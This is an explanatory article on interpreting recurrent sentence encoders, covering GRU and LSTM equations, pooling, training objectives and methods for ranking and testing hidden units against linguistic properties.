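# Explaining recurrent sentence encoders through hidden units and word contributions

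## What is a recurrent sentence encoder, and why is its output hard to read?

A sentence encoder is a neural network that maps a sentence of any length to a fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) called the sentence embedding. A six-word sentence and a forty-word sentence both become, say, 1,024 numbers, so other programs can search, compare or classify sentences with ordinary arithmetic. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A recurrent sentence encoder builds its embedding by reading the sentence one word at a time and updating a stored vector at each word.

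Recurrent networks dominated sequence modelling for about two decades, until the transformer appeared in 2017 (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024, *Were RNNs All We Needed?*). A transformer processes all the words of a text in parallel and connects each position directly to the others. Most sentence encoders are now transformers. Recurrence has since returned in state-space models such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. One Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion parameters was turned into a text encoder (Grantner, Sallinger and Flechl, 2026, *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models*). It averaged 64.3 on a collection of English tests, against 65.7 for a transformer of similar size with the same training. The methods for explaining recurrent encoders, however, were developed for two older designs, the LSTM and the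 GRU.

### Word vectors and hidden states

The encoder first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers it looks up in a table with one entry per vocabulary word. The builder can train these vectors along with the rest of the network or take them from another system. Either way, "dogs" has the same word vector wherever it appears in a sentence.

Context enters through the hidden state, the vector of activations that the network holds after reading a given word. Write $x_t$ for the word vector at position $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that word. The simplest recurrent network starts from $h_0 = 0$ and computes

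$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}).$$

$W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, the same at every position, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Each coordinate of $h_t$ is a hidden unit.

This network replaces its whole state at every word and is hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backwards from the output through every earlier step, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, showed that over many steps the signal either explodes or vanishes exponentially. With the logistic function, a common activation function whose slope never exceeds 0.25, the signal tends to vanish as long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute value. An early word then has almost no influence on what the network learns. To fix this, they let stored values pass from step to step unchanged and used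 gates to control access to them.

### The GRU and the LSTM

A gate is a learned value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of a unit the network keeps, overwrites or outputs. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is the simpler of the two standard designs, although it came later. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for translation. In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give, its equations are

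$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate for the new state. The update gate $z_t$ controls how the old state and the candidate are mixed, separately for each unit; *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares it to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. A unit keeps its old value when $z = 0$ and takes the candidate's value when $z = 1$. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much the old state contributes to the candidate. When it is near 0, the network computes the candidate as though the current word were the first in the sentence.

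*Learning Phrase Embeddings from Paraphrases with GRUs* (2017) illustrates both gates with the phrase "black cat". Suppose that at "cat" the update gates are close to 1 and the reset gates close to 0. The candidate then owes little to "black", the new state consists mostly of the candidate, and the vector for the phrase is mostly a vector for "cat". (Readers who go back to the original paper should note that its $z$ has the opposite sense: there it is the share of the old state that survives.)

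The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, keeps two vectors instead of one. The cell state $c_t$ stores information, and the hidden state $h_t$ is the portion of it that the rest of the network receives:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1})$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
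$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the candidate $\tilde c_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original version had only the input and output gates. The input gate was meant to protect stored contents from irrelevant words, and the output gate to protect other units from stored contents that are currently irrelevant. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate after observing that on a continuous stream of input the cell state could grow without limit until the network broke down.

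The GRU and the LSTM differ in two ways that matter for explaining an encoder. A GRU unit is always a weighted average of its old value and the candidate, so keeping more of one means taking less of the other. The LSTM sets the two amounts independently, so a cell's value can build up over successive words. The LSTM also has an output gate, which can keep a value in the cell state out of the hidden state for many words. Anyone inspecting the LSTM's units therefore has to look at both the cell state and the hidden state, and "hidden unit" can mean a coordinate of either.

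### A toy encoder

An encoder with two hidden units is small enough to run by hand. It starts from (0, 0) and follows the GRU's last equation:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate.

Each word has a fixed candidate and a fixed z, which applies to both units. The calculation for the sentence "Dogs chase cats" is as follows.

| Word | z | Candidate | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
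| dogs | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0.2 × (0, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| chase | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 × (0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.5) |
| cats | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 × (0.4, 0.5) + 0.5 × (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.25) |

The embedding of the sentence is (0.7, 0.25).

Unlike the toy, a full GRU computes its gates and its candidate from the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so "cats" would have one z after "chase" and another after "the". Some real models make the same simplification as the toy. Feng and colleagues created minGRU by removing this dependence on the previous state from the GRU, which makes it possible to train on all positions in parallel. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) prove that the simplest case of their state-space model reduces to the same rule, with a gate that depends only on the current word and the input itself as the candidate. Such models recover sensitivity to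 context by stacking layers, each of which receives the outputs of the one below.

### From many hidden states to one vector

A recurrent encoder produces $T$ hidden states for a sentence of $T$ words, but it must output one vector. The simplest choice is the last hidden state, which the network computes after reading the whole sentence; Cho and colleagues call it a summary of the whole input. The alternatives combine all the states. Mean pooling averages them, and max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across all positions. For the toy sentence, the last state is (0.7, 0.25), the mean is about (0.63, 0.25) and the maximum is (0.8, 0.5). The max-pooled vector takes 0.8 from the state just after "dogs" and 0.5 from the state just after "chase", so as a whole it matches none of the hidden states.

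Many encoders also use two recurrent networks, one that processes the sentence forward and one that processes it backward, and concatenate their states.

The choice affects accuracy. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained several encoders on the same data and fed their 4,096-number embeddings to simple classifiers for other tasks. A two-directional LSTM averaged 81.7% accuracy with mean pooling and 83.7% with max pooling. A two-directional GRU that used only its last states also averaged 81.7%.

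### What the encoders learn to predict

Training adjusts the weights of these networks until they do well at some task. For a general-purpose encoder, the task is mainly a way to train the encoder, and the builder later discards the part of the network that produced the answers. What the vector must encode depends on the task.

One training task is to reproduce the input sentence. *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015) describes a sequence autoencoder, in which the encoder compresses the input into a vector and a second recurrent network, the decoder, has to generate the same input from that vector. The vector is the only channel between the two networks, so training pushes it to retain the words and their order. *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (Hill et al., 2016) makes the task harder by corrupting the sentence first and asking for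 the original.

Skip-thought, which Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, introduced, asks for the neighbouring sentences instead. A GRU encodes a sentence from a novel, one decoder tries to generate the sentence before it and another the sentence after it. If $h$ is the embedding of sentence $i$, and $w^t_{i+1}$ is the $t$-th word of the next sentence, training maximises

$$\sum_t \log P(w^t_{i+1} \mid w^{<t}_{i+1}, h) + \sum_t \log P(w^t_{i-1} \mid w^{<t}_{i-1}, h),$$

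the total log-probability of the two neighbours' words, each given the words before it and the embedding. Kiros and colleagues trained on 74 million sentences from some 11,000 books, with 2,400 hidden units in the one-directional version. The exact wording of the sentence matters here only so far as it helps to guess what surrounds it.

A language model has a more local goal, to predict the next word from the hidden state at every position. Dai and Le also used language models as a starting point for text classifiers, and on film reviews these made slightly more errors than classifiers that started from autoencoders. They suggest, but did not test, that the hidden state of a language model may capture only what is useful for the next few words. Some networks in this literature predict the next character instead of the next word.

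The last goal is less common but has been important for the study of word contributions. IMAGINET, from Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi (2015), in *Learning language through pictures*, consists of two GRUs with 1,024 units each that share one table of word vectors. Both read the caption of a photograph. The textual network predicts the next word at each step. The visual network predicts nothing until the caption ends, and then has to produce from its final hidden state a list of 4,096 numbers that an image-recognition network computed from the photograph. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors,

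$$L = \alpha L^T + (1 - \alpha) L^V,$$

where $L^T$ is the error on words, $L^V$ the error on the image, and $\alpha$ was 0.1 in the main version. Because the image comes only at the end, the visual network's final state has to hold every aspect of the caption that the prediction needs. It has no comparable reason to hold aspects that leave no mark on a photograph. The pair is useful for comparison, since the two networks learn from the same captions and differ in what they have to predict.

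Conneau and colleagues trained their encoders on 570,000 pairs of sentences in which human annotators had marked whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

### Why the embedding is opaque

The toy embedding (0.7, 0.25) is easy to read only because we know what its two coordinates mean. The candidates for both animals are (1, 0) and the candidate for the verb is (0, 1), so the first coordinate represents animals and the second represents the verb. A trained encoder doesn't come with a description of what each coordinate means.

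Such a vector is hard to interpret partly because its components are a complex, non-linear function of the input, as Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) observe in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. In a GRU, the gate of a single unit at the third word depends on all the units after the second word, which in turn depend on all the units after the first. The gate then multiplies quantities that also depend on the earlier words, so a word's effect on a coordinate varies with its neighbours and its position. Chrupała and colleagues saw this in IMAGINET when they gave it captions and looked at the images that best matched its predictions. For a caption about kitchen utensils hanging from a board, the network treated the utensils as the topic and "kitchen" as a qualifier. When they scrambled the words, "kitchen" became the topic.

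The other part lies in training. None of the goals above rewards a coordinate for standing for anything. In IMAGINET the final state $h$ affects the predicted image only through a product $Vh$, with $V$ a matrix of learned weights. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$Vh = (VR^{-1})(Rh),$$

so a network whose final state was $Rh$, with every coordinate a mixture of the old ones, could make exactly the same predictions by using $VR^{-1}$ in place of $V$. The error on the training task cannot distinguish a tidy arrangement from a scrambled one. The recurrence itself is less indifferent, because gates act on one unit at a time, and this is a reason to think that single units might sometimes carry a recognisable property. But it is no guarantee, and even the numbering of the units is arbitrary: swap two units together with all their weights and the network computes the same function.

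The way a sentence vector's numbers look is a poor guide to the information they contain, and a recent state-space model gives an extreme example. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) extracted the raw final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained to predict the next word, with no further training as a sentence encoder. The vector begins −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0032 for "The cat sat on the mat" and −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0033 for "Quantum entanglement defies classical intuition". The average cosine similarity across 1,000 sentence pairs was 0.9999. Wagh and Singh conclude that the vectors are effectively constant, and a classifier they trained on them to judge grammatical acceptability learned nothing. Yet in their single trial on positive and negative film reviews, a classifier using the same kind of vector was right 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing,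 so the small differences between vectors evidently carry some information.

### Two families of methods and an objection

Researchers have tried to interpret these encoders in two main ways. One is to look for single hidden units whose activation follows some property of the text as the network processes it. For example, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) found units in character-level LSTMs that switch on inside quotation marks. The other way, called attribution, is to give each input word a number, or word score, for how much it contributed to the result. Kádár and colleagues did both for IMAGINET. They scored the words of captions by their effect on the final vector, and they searched for the contexts that most strongly activate particular units.

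In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) objected to both families in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. In a few sentences of a review of earlier work, which name the studies by Karpathy and colleagues and by Kádár and colleagues, they wrote that the methods depend on the particular model and do not carry over to arbitrary sentence representations. They added that after all the analysis "it is still not clear what is captured by the final sentence embeddings". They proposed ignoring the model's inner workings and training a classifier to recover properties of the sentence from the embedding alone.

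The two parts of the objection are independent, and they don't seem equally strong. The complaint that the methods depend on the model clearly applies to studying units, since an embedding made by averaging word vectors has no recurrent units to watch. It applies less well to word scores. Kádár and colleagues compute theirs by comparing the final vectors of two versions of a sentence, and they say the technique suits any network that embeds sentences in a space of fixed dimension. The complaint about content is harder to dismiss, since a unit's label describes how that unit behaves during reading, and a word score is an amount. Someone who knew that the toy encoder's first unit responds to animals, and exactly how much "cats" contributed, would still have to find out whether (0.7, 0.25) records which animal did the chasing.

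## How do you find a hidden unit that follows a linguistic property?

The units of a trained encoder have no labels, so researchers have to search for those that follow a recognisable property. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, distinguish two ways to do this. In concept search, a researcher picks a unit, collects the places in a text where its activation is high and tries to name what they share. In neuron search, the researcher starts with a property, such as being a plural noun, marks every word in a corpus that has it, and ranks the units by how well their activations match the marks. Both methods find correlations. With a thousand units and dozens of candidate properties, some pairs will match by luck, and others because both depend on something simpler, such as a word's position in the sentence.

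### Patterns across all the units

The oldest approach does not look for single units. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network without gates to predict the next word of sentences from a small artificial grammar. The network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items. It received each word as an arbitrary code that did not indicate whether the word was a noun or a verb, singular or plural. Relative clauses made the task hard. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", four words earlier, even though the clause between them has its own singular subject and verb.

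The network learned to predict such verbs, so its hidden state had to carry the number of the first noun somehow. Elman saw no guarantee that the dimensions of interest would line up with individual hidden units. He therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the recorded hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The position of a hidden state on component $k$ is

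$$p_{k,t} = v_k \cdot (h_t - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state and $v_k$ is a list of 70 weights, one per unit.

Elman plotted these positions word by word. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training, the positions on the second component differed after the first word, stayed apart through the relative clause, and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects what can follow. Components 1 and 3 together separated verbs that must take an object from verbs that cannot. On components 1 and 11, a relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause, but displaced to one side. A second embedded clause was displaced further, and this pattern broke down after about three levels of embedding.

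The analysis orders components by variance, which need not be related to grammar. In simple sentences, the number of the subject only slightly changed the paths, and Elman found the relevant component by inspection. A property that moves the hidden state very little could easily go unnoticed. Every component also mixes all 70 units, so the method can detect a property in the hidden state without assigning it to any unit.

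### Colouring the text by one cell

Karpathy and colleagues looked at single units in networks they trained to predict the next character of two texts, *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). The networks had one to three layers, and the largest single-layer LSTMs had 512 cells. They then printed stretches of text with each character coloured by the tanh of one cell's value, from red for −1 to blue for +1. If a cell follows something visible in the text, that stretch of text appears as a block of colour with clean edges.

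Several cells followed a recognizable property of the text. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed slowly with every character until the line break, in effect counting the line's length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings, or inside the brackets after an "if" in the code. The activation of another grew as the code became more deeply indented.

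The quotation cell is the most striking case because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training unrolled the network for only 100 characters at a time. Error signals could not travel back further than that, so nothing in training directly rewarded the network for remembering an opening quotation mark for longer. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first form on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. The long span is also some evidence that the cell depends on the quotation marks themselves and isn't just a timer started by the opening mark.

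Holding a value that long requires a forget gate very close to 1. Without fresh input, a cell with a forget gate of 0.9 would keep $0.9^{230}$ of its value, which is practically nothing, and keeping even half would take a gate of about 0.997. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9). Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells act as nearly perfect accumulators. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no cell simply ignored the past. No output gate was always open or always shut. In the lowest layer, gates seldom came near either limit, a pattern that appeared in all their models and that they could not explain. These statistics can shorten the list of cells worth inspecting for long-range properties, but they don't show which property a cell follows.

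Sajjad and colleagues call colouring qualitative and subjective, and note that it does not scale to a whole network and tends to miss groups of units that carry a property jointly. It is also better suited to properties with clear typographical boundaries, which a reader can check at a glance, than to properties that typography does not mark, such as being the object of a preposition.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive tool for studying groups of hidden units. The user highlights a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool collects every unit that stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold on the word just before or just after the phrase. The tool then searches the corpus for other passages where many of the same units are on. In a two-layer LSTM with 650 hidden units, trained to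 predict the next word of newspaper text, highlighting "a very marked improvement" produced matches that were all noun phrases, though they began with different words. Highlighting a phrase that began with "has invited" produced verb phrases.

Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm or deny a hypothesis. To follow this one up, they computed the on-off pattern for every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and applied principal component analysis to the patterns, which separated noun phrases from verb phrases. They also report that single units with a readable meaning were rare in text, except for those that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. In a network trained on the chords of pop songs, by contrast, single units switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. If readable units are generally rare in text, Karpathy and colleagues'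 best-known cells are unusual.

### Ranking the contexts of a unit

Kádár and colleagues sort a unit's activations rather than browse them. In their method, top-K contexts, the researcher runs every sentence of a corpus through the network and stores the activations in a matrix $M$, with one row per hidden unit and one column per word position. The researcher then sorts a unit's row from highest to lowest activation and reads the first twenty or so positions together with the preceding words. For the toy encoder and the sentence "Dogs chase cats", the first row is (0.8, 0.4, 0.7), so the sorted order is "dogs", "cats", "chase". A reader who looked only at the top two would correctly label the unit "animals".

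They applied this to the two GRUs of IMAGINET, using captions that were not in the training data. In the image-predicting network, one unit's top contexts all concerned home electronics ("and a laptop", "cables on it", "cords and cables"), and another's concerned teddy bears. In the word-predicting network, one unit was most active when a vehicle came before a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". Another responded to a longer template, as in "a dog sticking its head" and "white cat sticking his head".

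They also plotted the activations of some units over whole captions. One unit in the image-predicting network was modestly active at the first food mentioned and strongly active at a second food that accompanied it. In a caption with broccoli on a plate with potatoes, its activation rose at "broccoli", fell at "on a", rose again at "plate" and "with", and peaked at "potatoes". A label based only on the peak word would have left out the condition that another food came first.

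The method assumes that high activation indicates importance, as Kádár and colleagues state. However, a GRU's hidden units range from −1 to 1, and a strongly negative value can affect later computation as much as a positive one. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit that takes high positive values on third-person present-tense verbs such as "supports" and high negative values on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". A top-K list for that unit would contain only present-tense verbs, so it would not show that the unit separates two tenses.

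The list also depends on what the corpus contains. Sajjad and colleagues describe a unit that seemed, from its top contexts, to stand for horse racing. When researchers generated new sentences to activate it, they found that it stood for racing in general. In the image captions, a unit that follows rows of similar objects could look like a teddy-bear unit if the rows people photograph are usually rows of teddy bears.

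Researchers also have to choose which units to show. Kádár and colleagues' table of examples includes five of the 1,024 units in each network. Readable examples show that such units exist, but they can't support a claim about the whole network or about how two networks differ.

### Scoring every unit with mutual information

In the published version of their study, Kádár and colleagues scored all the units. They asked how much one learns about a word's context from a unit's activation at that word. For unit $i$, let $A_i$ be its activation, sorted into bins that each hold 5% of its values, which makes twenty bins. Let $C$ be the context. The mutual information between them is

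$$I(A_i; C) = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} p(a,c)\,\log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}.$$

The fraction compares how often bin $a$ and context $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Suppose there were only two bins and two contexts, each occurring half the time. If the unit is always high in one context and low in the other, the two combinations that occur have probability 1/2 each, and the score is log 2, about 0.69. If the unit's activation is independent of context, all four combinations have probability 1/4, every logarithm is log 1, and the score is 0. A unit that is low in the context of interest scores as well as one that is high, so the measure can find such units, which top-K lists miss.

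Contexts were either lexical, meaning the word itself or the last two or three words, or structural, meaning the dependency labels of those same words. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject, determiner or object of a preposition. Kádár and colleagues expected the word-predicting network to follow grammatical constructions more closely than the image-predicting network, since grammar helps predict the next word but is barely visible in a photograph.

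They computed the logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' median scores over all units. To check the result's stability, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 bootstrap replicates, which are samples drawn with replacement from the original data. The ratio favoured the word-predicting network much more strongly for structural contexts than for lexical ones, and the two sets of bootstrap results did not overlap for single words, pairs or triples. A separate language model, trained on the same captions without any images, differed only a little from the word-predicting half of IMAGINET. This suggests that the task of predicting words produces the pattern, and that sharing word vectors with an image network has little effect on it.

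The absolute scores are harder to interpret, and Kádár and colleagues warn against comparing them between types of context. Rare contexts inflate the scores. A triple of words that occurs only once falls into a single bin, so the formula scores it as perfectly informative (log 20, or about 3.0) even if the unit's activations are random. Comparing two networks on the same captions removes much of this problem, since both are scored on the same rare triples. The bootstrap measures variation in the data, so it can't show whether two more networks with new random starting weights would differ in the same way.

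Networks with different median scores can also have similar top-scoring units. In all three networks, the units that scored highest for triples of dependency labels looked similar. Their strongest contexts tended to contain a word for a person followed by a participle or a preposition, as in "people sitting in" or "man carrying a", although only two of the top five in the image-predicting network clearly fitted this pattern.

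Mutual information also doesn't show why a unit and a context are associated. Captions tend to open with an article and a noun that is the subject, so a unit that only counted words would share information with the dependency labels and might score fairly well for syntax.

### Ranking units by a classifier's weights

One way to control for simple cues is to give them to a classifier along with the hidden units. In the preprint, Kádár and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a word's dependency label from both the hidden state at that word and the word itself with its recent predecessors, in sequences of up to four words. If the words alone suffice, the classifier can rely on them, so a unit that still gets a large weight probably carries information that the nearby words do not.

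The results were mixed. For possessives, the example unit from the word-predicting network was active at "his", "her" and "their". These words form a grammatical group, but the unit may only be responding to a short list of words. For objects of prepositions, a unit in the same network had a more abstract pattern. All twenty of its top contexts consisted of a preposition, a determiner and a noun related to the outdoors, and it was active at the end of the sequence rather than at the preposition. This unit therefore combined a grammatical relation with a topic.

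Dalvi and colleagues turned classifier weights into a full ranking. Their procedure starts with a corpus in which each word $i$ has a label $l_i$, such as its part of speech, and a hidden state $z_i$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ learns to predict the label from the hidden state by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

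The first term is the classification error. The term with $\lambda_1$ penalises the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, which favours a few specialised units. The term with $\lambda_2$ penalises the squares of the weights, which spreads the weight among units that carry the same information instead of concentrating it on an arbitrary one. The searches that found the sentiment unit and the units for grammatical number each used only one of these penalties.

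For a single label, Dalvi and colleagues rank units by the absolute values of their weights. To rank units for a set of labels, they start with the few units that account for a small percentage of the total weight for each label, then raise the percentage step by step and add new units to the list as they appear.

They tried this on an LSTM language model and on the encoder of an LSTM translation system. To test a ranking, they kept only some of the units and set the rest to zero in the input to the classifier. For English parts of speech in the translation system, the classifier reached 93.5% accuracy with all units, 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth, so the ranking was far from arbitrary. But when they trained a new classifier on each tenth alone, accuracy was 89.1% for the top tenth and 80.6% for the bottom tenth. Even the lowest-ranked units evidently carried much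 information about parts of speech. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied a similar analysis to transformers and found that interjections depended on few units and verbs on many.

A baseline that gives each English word its most frequent part of speech, without any network, is right 91.6% of the time, so the hidden states added only about two percentage points of accuracy. For French, the classifier on the language model's hidden states did slightly worse than this baseline, with 92.4% against 92.8%. A classifier can therefore achieve most of its accuracy by recognising words, and the units it ranks highly may be those that help to tell words apart.

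The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the unit. If one unit varies between −0.1 and 0.1 and another between −1 and 1, the classifier needs a weight ten times as large on the first unit for the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling every unit to the same mean and variance before training the classifier.

### Ranking units by agreement between networks

All classifier methods need labels, and so they can find only properties that somebody thought to annotate. Dalvi and colleagues' other method needs none. They divided their training data into three parts and trained a separate network on each, with the same design and different random starting weights. A property that matters for the task, they reasoned, should turn up in all three. They ran the networks over the same text and scored each unit by its best match in another network:

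$$\text{score}(i,j) = \max_{i' \neq i,\; j'} \rho(a_{ij}, a_{i'j'}).$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the list of activations of unit $j$ in network $i$, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion.

Translation quality collapsed when the researchers switched off the top fifty units in this ranking, but hardly changed when they switched off the bottom fifty. Simpler rankings that use a single network, such as ranking units by variance, shared fewer than 10% of their top fifty units with this one.

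Several of the top units followed the position of a word in the sentence. In one example from Dalvi and colleagues, the unit's activation starts strongly negative, passes through zero in the middle of the sentence and ends strongly positive. The classifier method found the same position units when the labels were beginning, middle and end. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement suggests that the position units are not accidents. Other highly ranked units responded to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation.

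A unit whose activation rises steadily through the sentence can mislead a search for grammar, because it will correlate with every property that tends to come late, including the final full stop. This will happen in every network, so finding the same correlation in several networks doesn't show whether the unit follows position or the property. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare words in the same position that differ in the property, or give the classifier position as a competing input, as Kádár and colleagues did with words.

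The method will overlook a property that every network encodes if each network spreads it over a different mixture of units. The formula also looks for the largest positive correlation. Reversing the sign of an LSTM cell, together with the weights that produce its candidate and those that read its output, doesn't change the function the network computes. But two units that differ only in this way have a correlation of −1, so the method doesn't count them as a match. The ranking also doesn't show what each unit follows, so someone still has to read contexts to find out.

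### Do the rankings agree?

Researchers have usually chosen between two rankings of units by training a classifier on the top units of each and comparing accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in nine languages, using multilingual transformers with 768 units per layer. They compared the linear classifier of Dalvi and colleagues with a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that each unit's values follow a bell curve, and tested each classifier with the other's ranking.

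In roughly half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one classifier did better with randomly chosen units, or even with its ranking reversed, than the other did with its own best units, so comparing their results was not a valid test of the rankings. The Gaussian classifier often won because it was better at memorising which word has which label. Antverg and Belinkov detected this by giving words random labels and measuring how well each classifier learned them.

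They also introduced a ranking that needs no classifier, called Probeless. For an attribute with two values, such as singular and plural, it computes the average hidden state for each value and ranks the units by the absolute difference,

$$r = \lvert q(\text{singular}) - q(\text{plural}) \rvert.$$

When a property has more than two values, the ranking adds up the differences over all pairs of values. In one layer, 70 of the top 100 units for grammatical number in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

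*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six ranking methods on three transformers. Nobody has a list of the correct units for a property, so the paper scores each method by whether its top units also appear near the top of other methods' lists. The table gives the results for parts of speech in the transformer BERT. Accuracy is for a classifier trained on a method's top 30 units. Overlap is the number of units that a method's list shares with another method's list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two, averaged over the other methods.

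| Method | A unit ranks high if | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | its average differs most between words with and without the property | 0.92 | 0.269 |
| Elastic net (Dalvi and colleagues) | it has a large weight under both penalties | not given | 0.258 |
| Lasso | it has a large weight under the first penalty only | 0.93 | 0.240 |
| Ridge | it has a large weight under the second penalty only | 0.95 | 0.177 |
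| Intersection over union | it exceeds a threshold on the same words that have the property | 0.91 | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | it adds most to a classifier that assumes bell curves | not given | 0.086 |
| Random choice | – | 0.81 | 0.021 |

Thirty random units gave 81% accuracy and a hundred gave 92%, compared with 95% to 98% for the ranked lists. Accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether a method has found the right units. Ranking the methods by accuracy would also have put Ridge first, though its overlap with the other methods is only moderate.

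The overlap of more than 60% that Fan and colleagues emphasise among the best methods applies to the closest pairs, such as Probeless and the elastic net, which shared up to 66% of their top units. The averages in the table are much lower, and the Gaussian method overlapped little with the others. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness of voting, which is that similar methods can reinforce each other's choices. Three of the six methods here are the same linear classifier with different penalties. Probeless is more independent, so its agreement with them is stronger evidence, but all of these methods look for association with a label. If position or word identity accounts for the association, they can all support the same wrong description of a unit. Both comparisons used transformers, and a different method may work better for an LSTM's accumulating cells.

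Antverg and Belinkov added a test that uses neither classifiers nor votes. They shifted the top-ranked units from their average for one value of an attribute towards their average for the other, and checked whether the model's output changed to match, for instance from "sleeps" to "slept". For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting 50 units chosen by Probeless produced the same word in the other gender in 37% of cases. The linear ranking reached 29% with 50 units, and the Gaussian ranking 25% with 80. Probeless also did best in most of the other cases, although it had usually come last when they judged the rankings by classifier accuracy. However, shifting its units also caused more errors unrelated to the attribute.

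## Does the network use such a unit, and is the property held there alone?

A search for units finds a correlation, for example that a unit's activation is high whenever the subject of the sentence is plural. People often then claim that the network uses the unit to produce its output, and that no other part of the network encodes the property. Each claim needs its own evidence.

To find out whether the network uses a unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation while the network runs and compare the outputs. In ablation, the researcher fixes the activation, usually at zero, and looks for new errors. Fixing it at another value shows whether the output shifts in the direction expected from the unit's label. Finding out whether the property is also held elsewhere requires removing the unit and trying to recover the property from the remaining units.

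Suppose a network chooses between a singular and a plural verb by adding two units, $u_1 + u_2$, and picking the plural if the sum is positive. Both units are +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. If we fix $u_1$ at zero, the sum is still +1 or −1, so the network makes the same choices as before, even though it was using $u_1$. Now suppose there is a third unit with the same activations but an outgoing weight of zero. It correlates with number just as well, but the network doesn't use it. Ablating either $u_1$ or the third unit leaves the network's choices unchanged, so an ablation with no effect can't show that a unit is unused.

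An ablation that does damage is easier to interpret, but only if the damage is specific. When Dalvi and colleagues switched off the fifty units that agreed best between networks, translation collapsed. Those units clearly mattered, but such general damage doesn't show what any one of them did.

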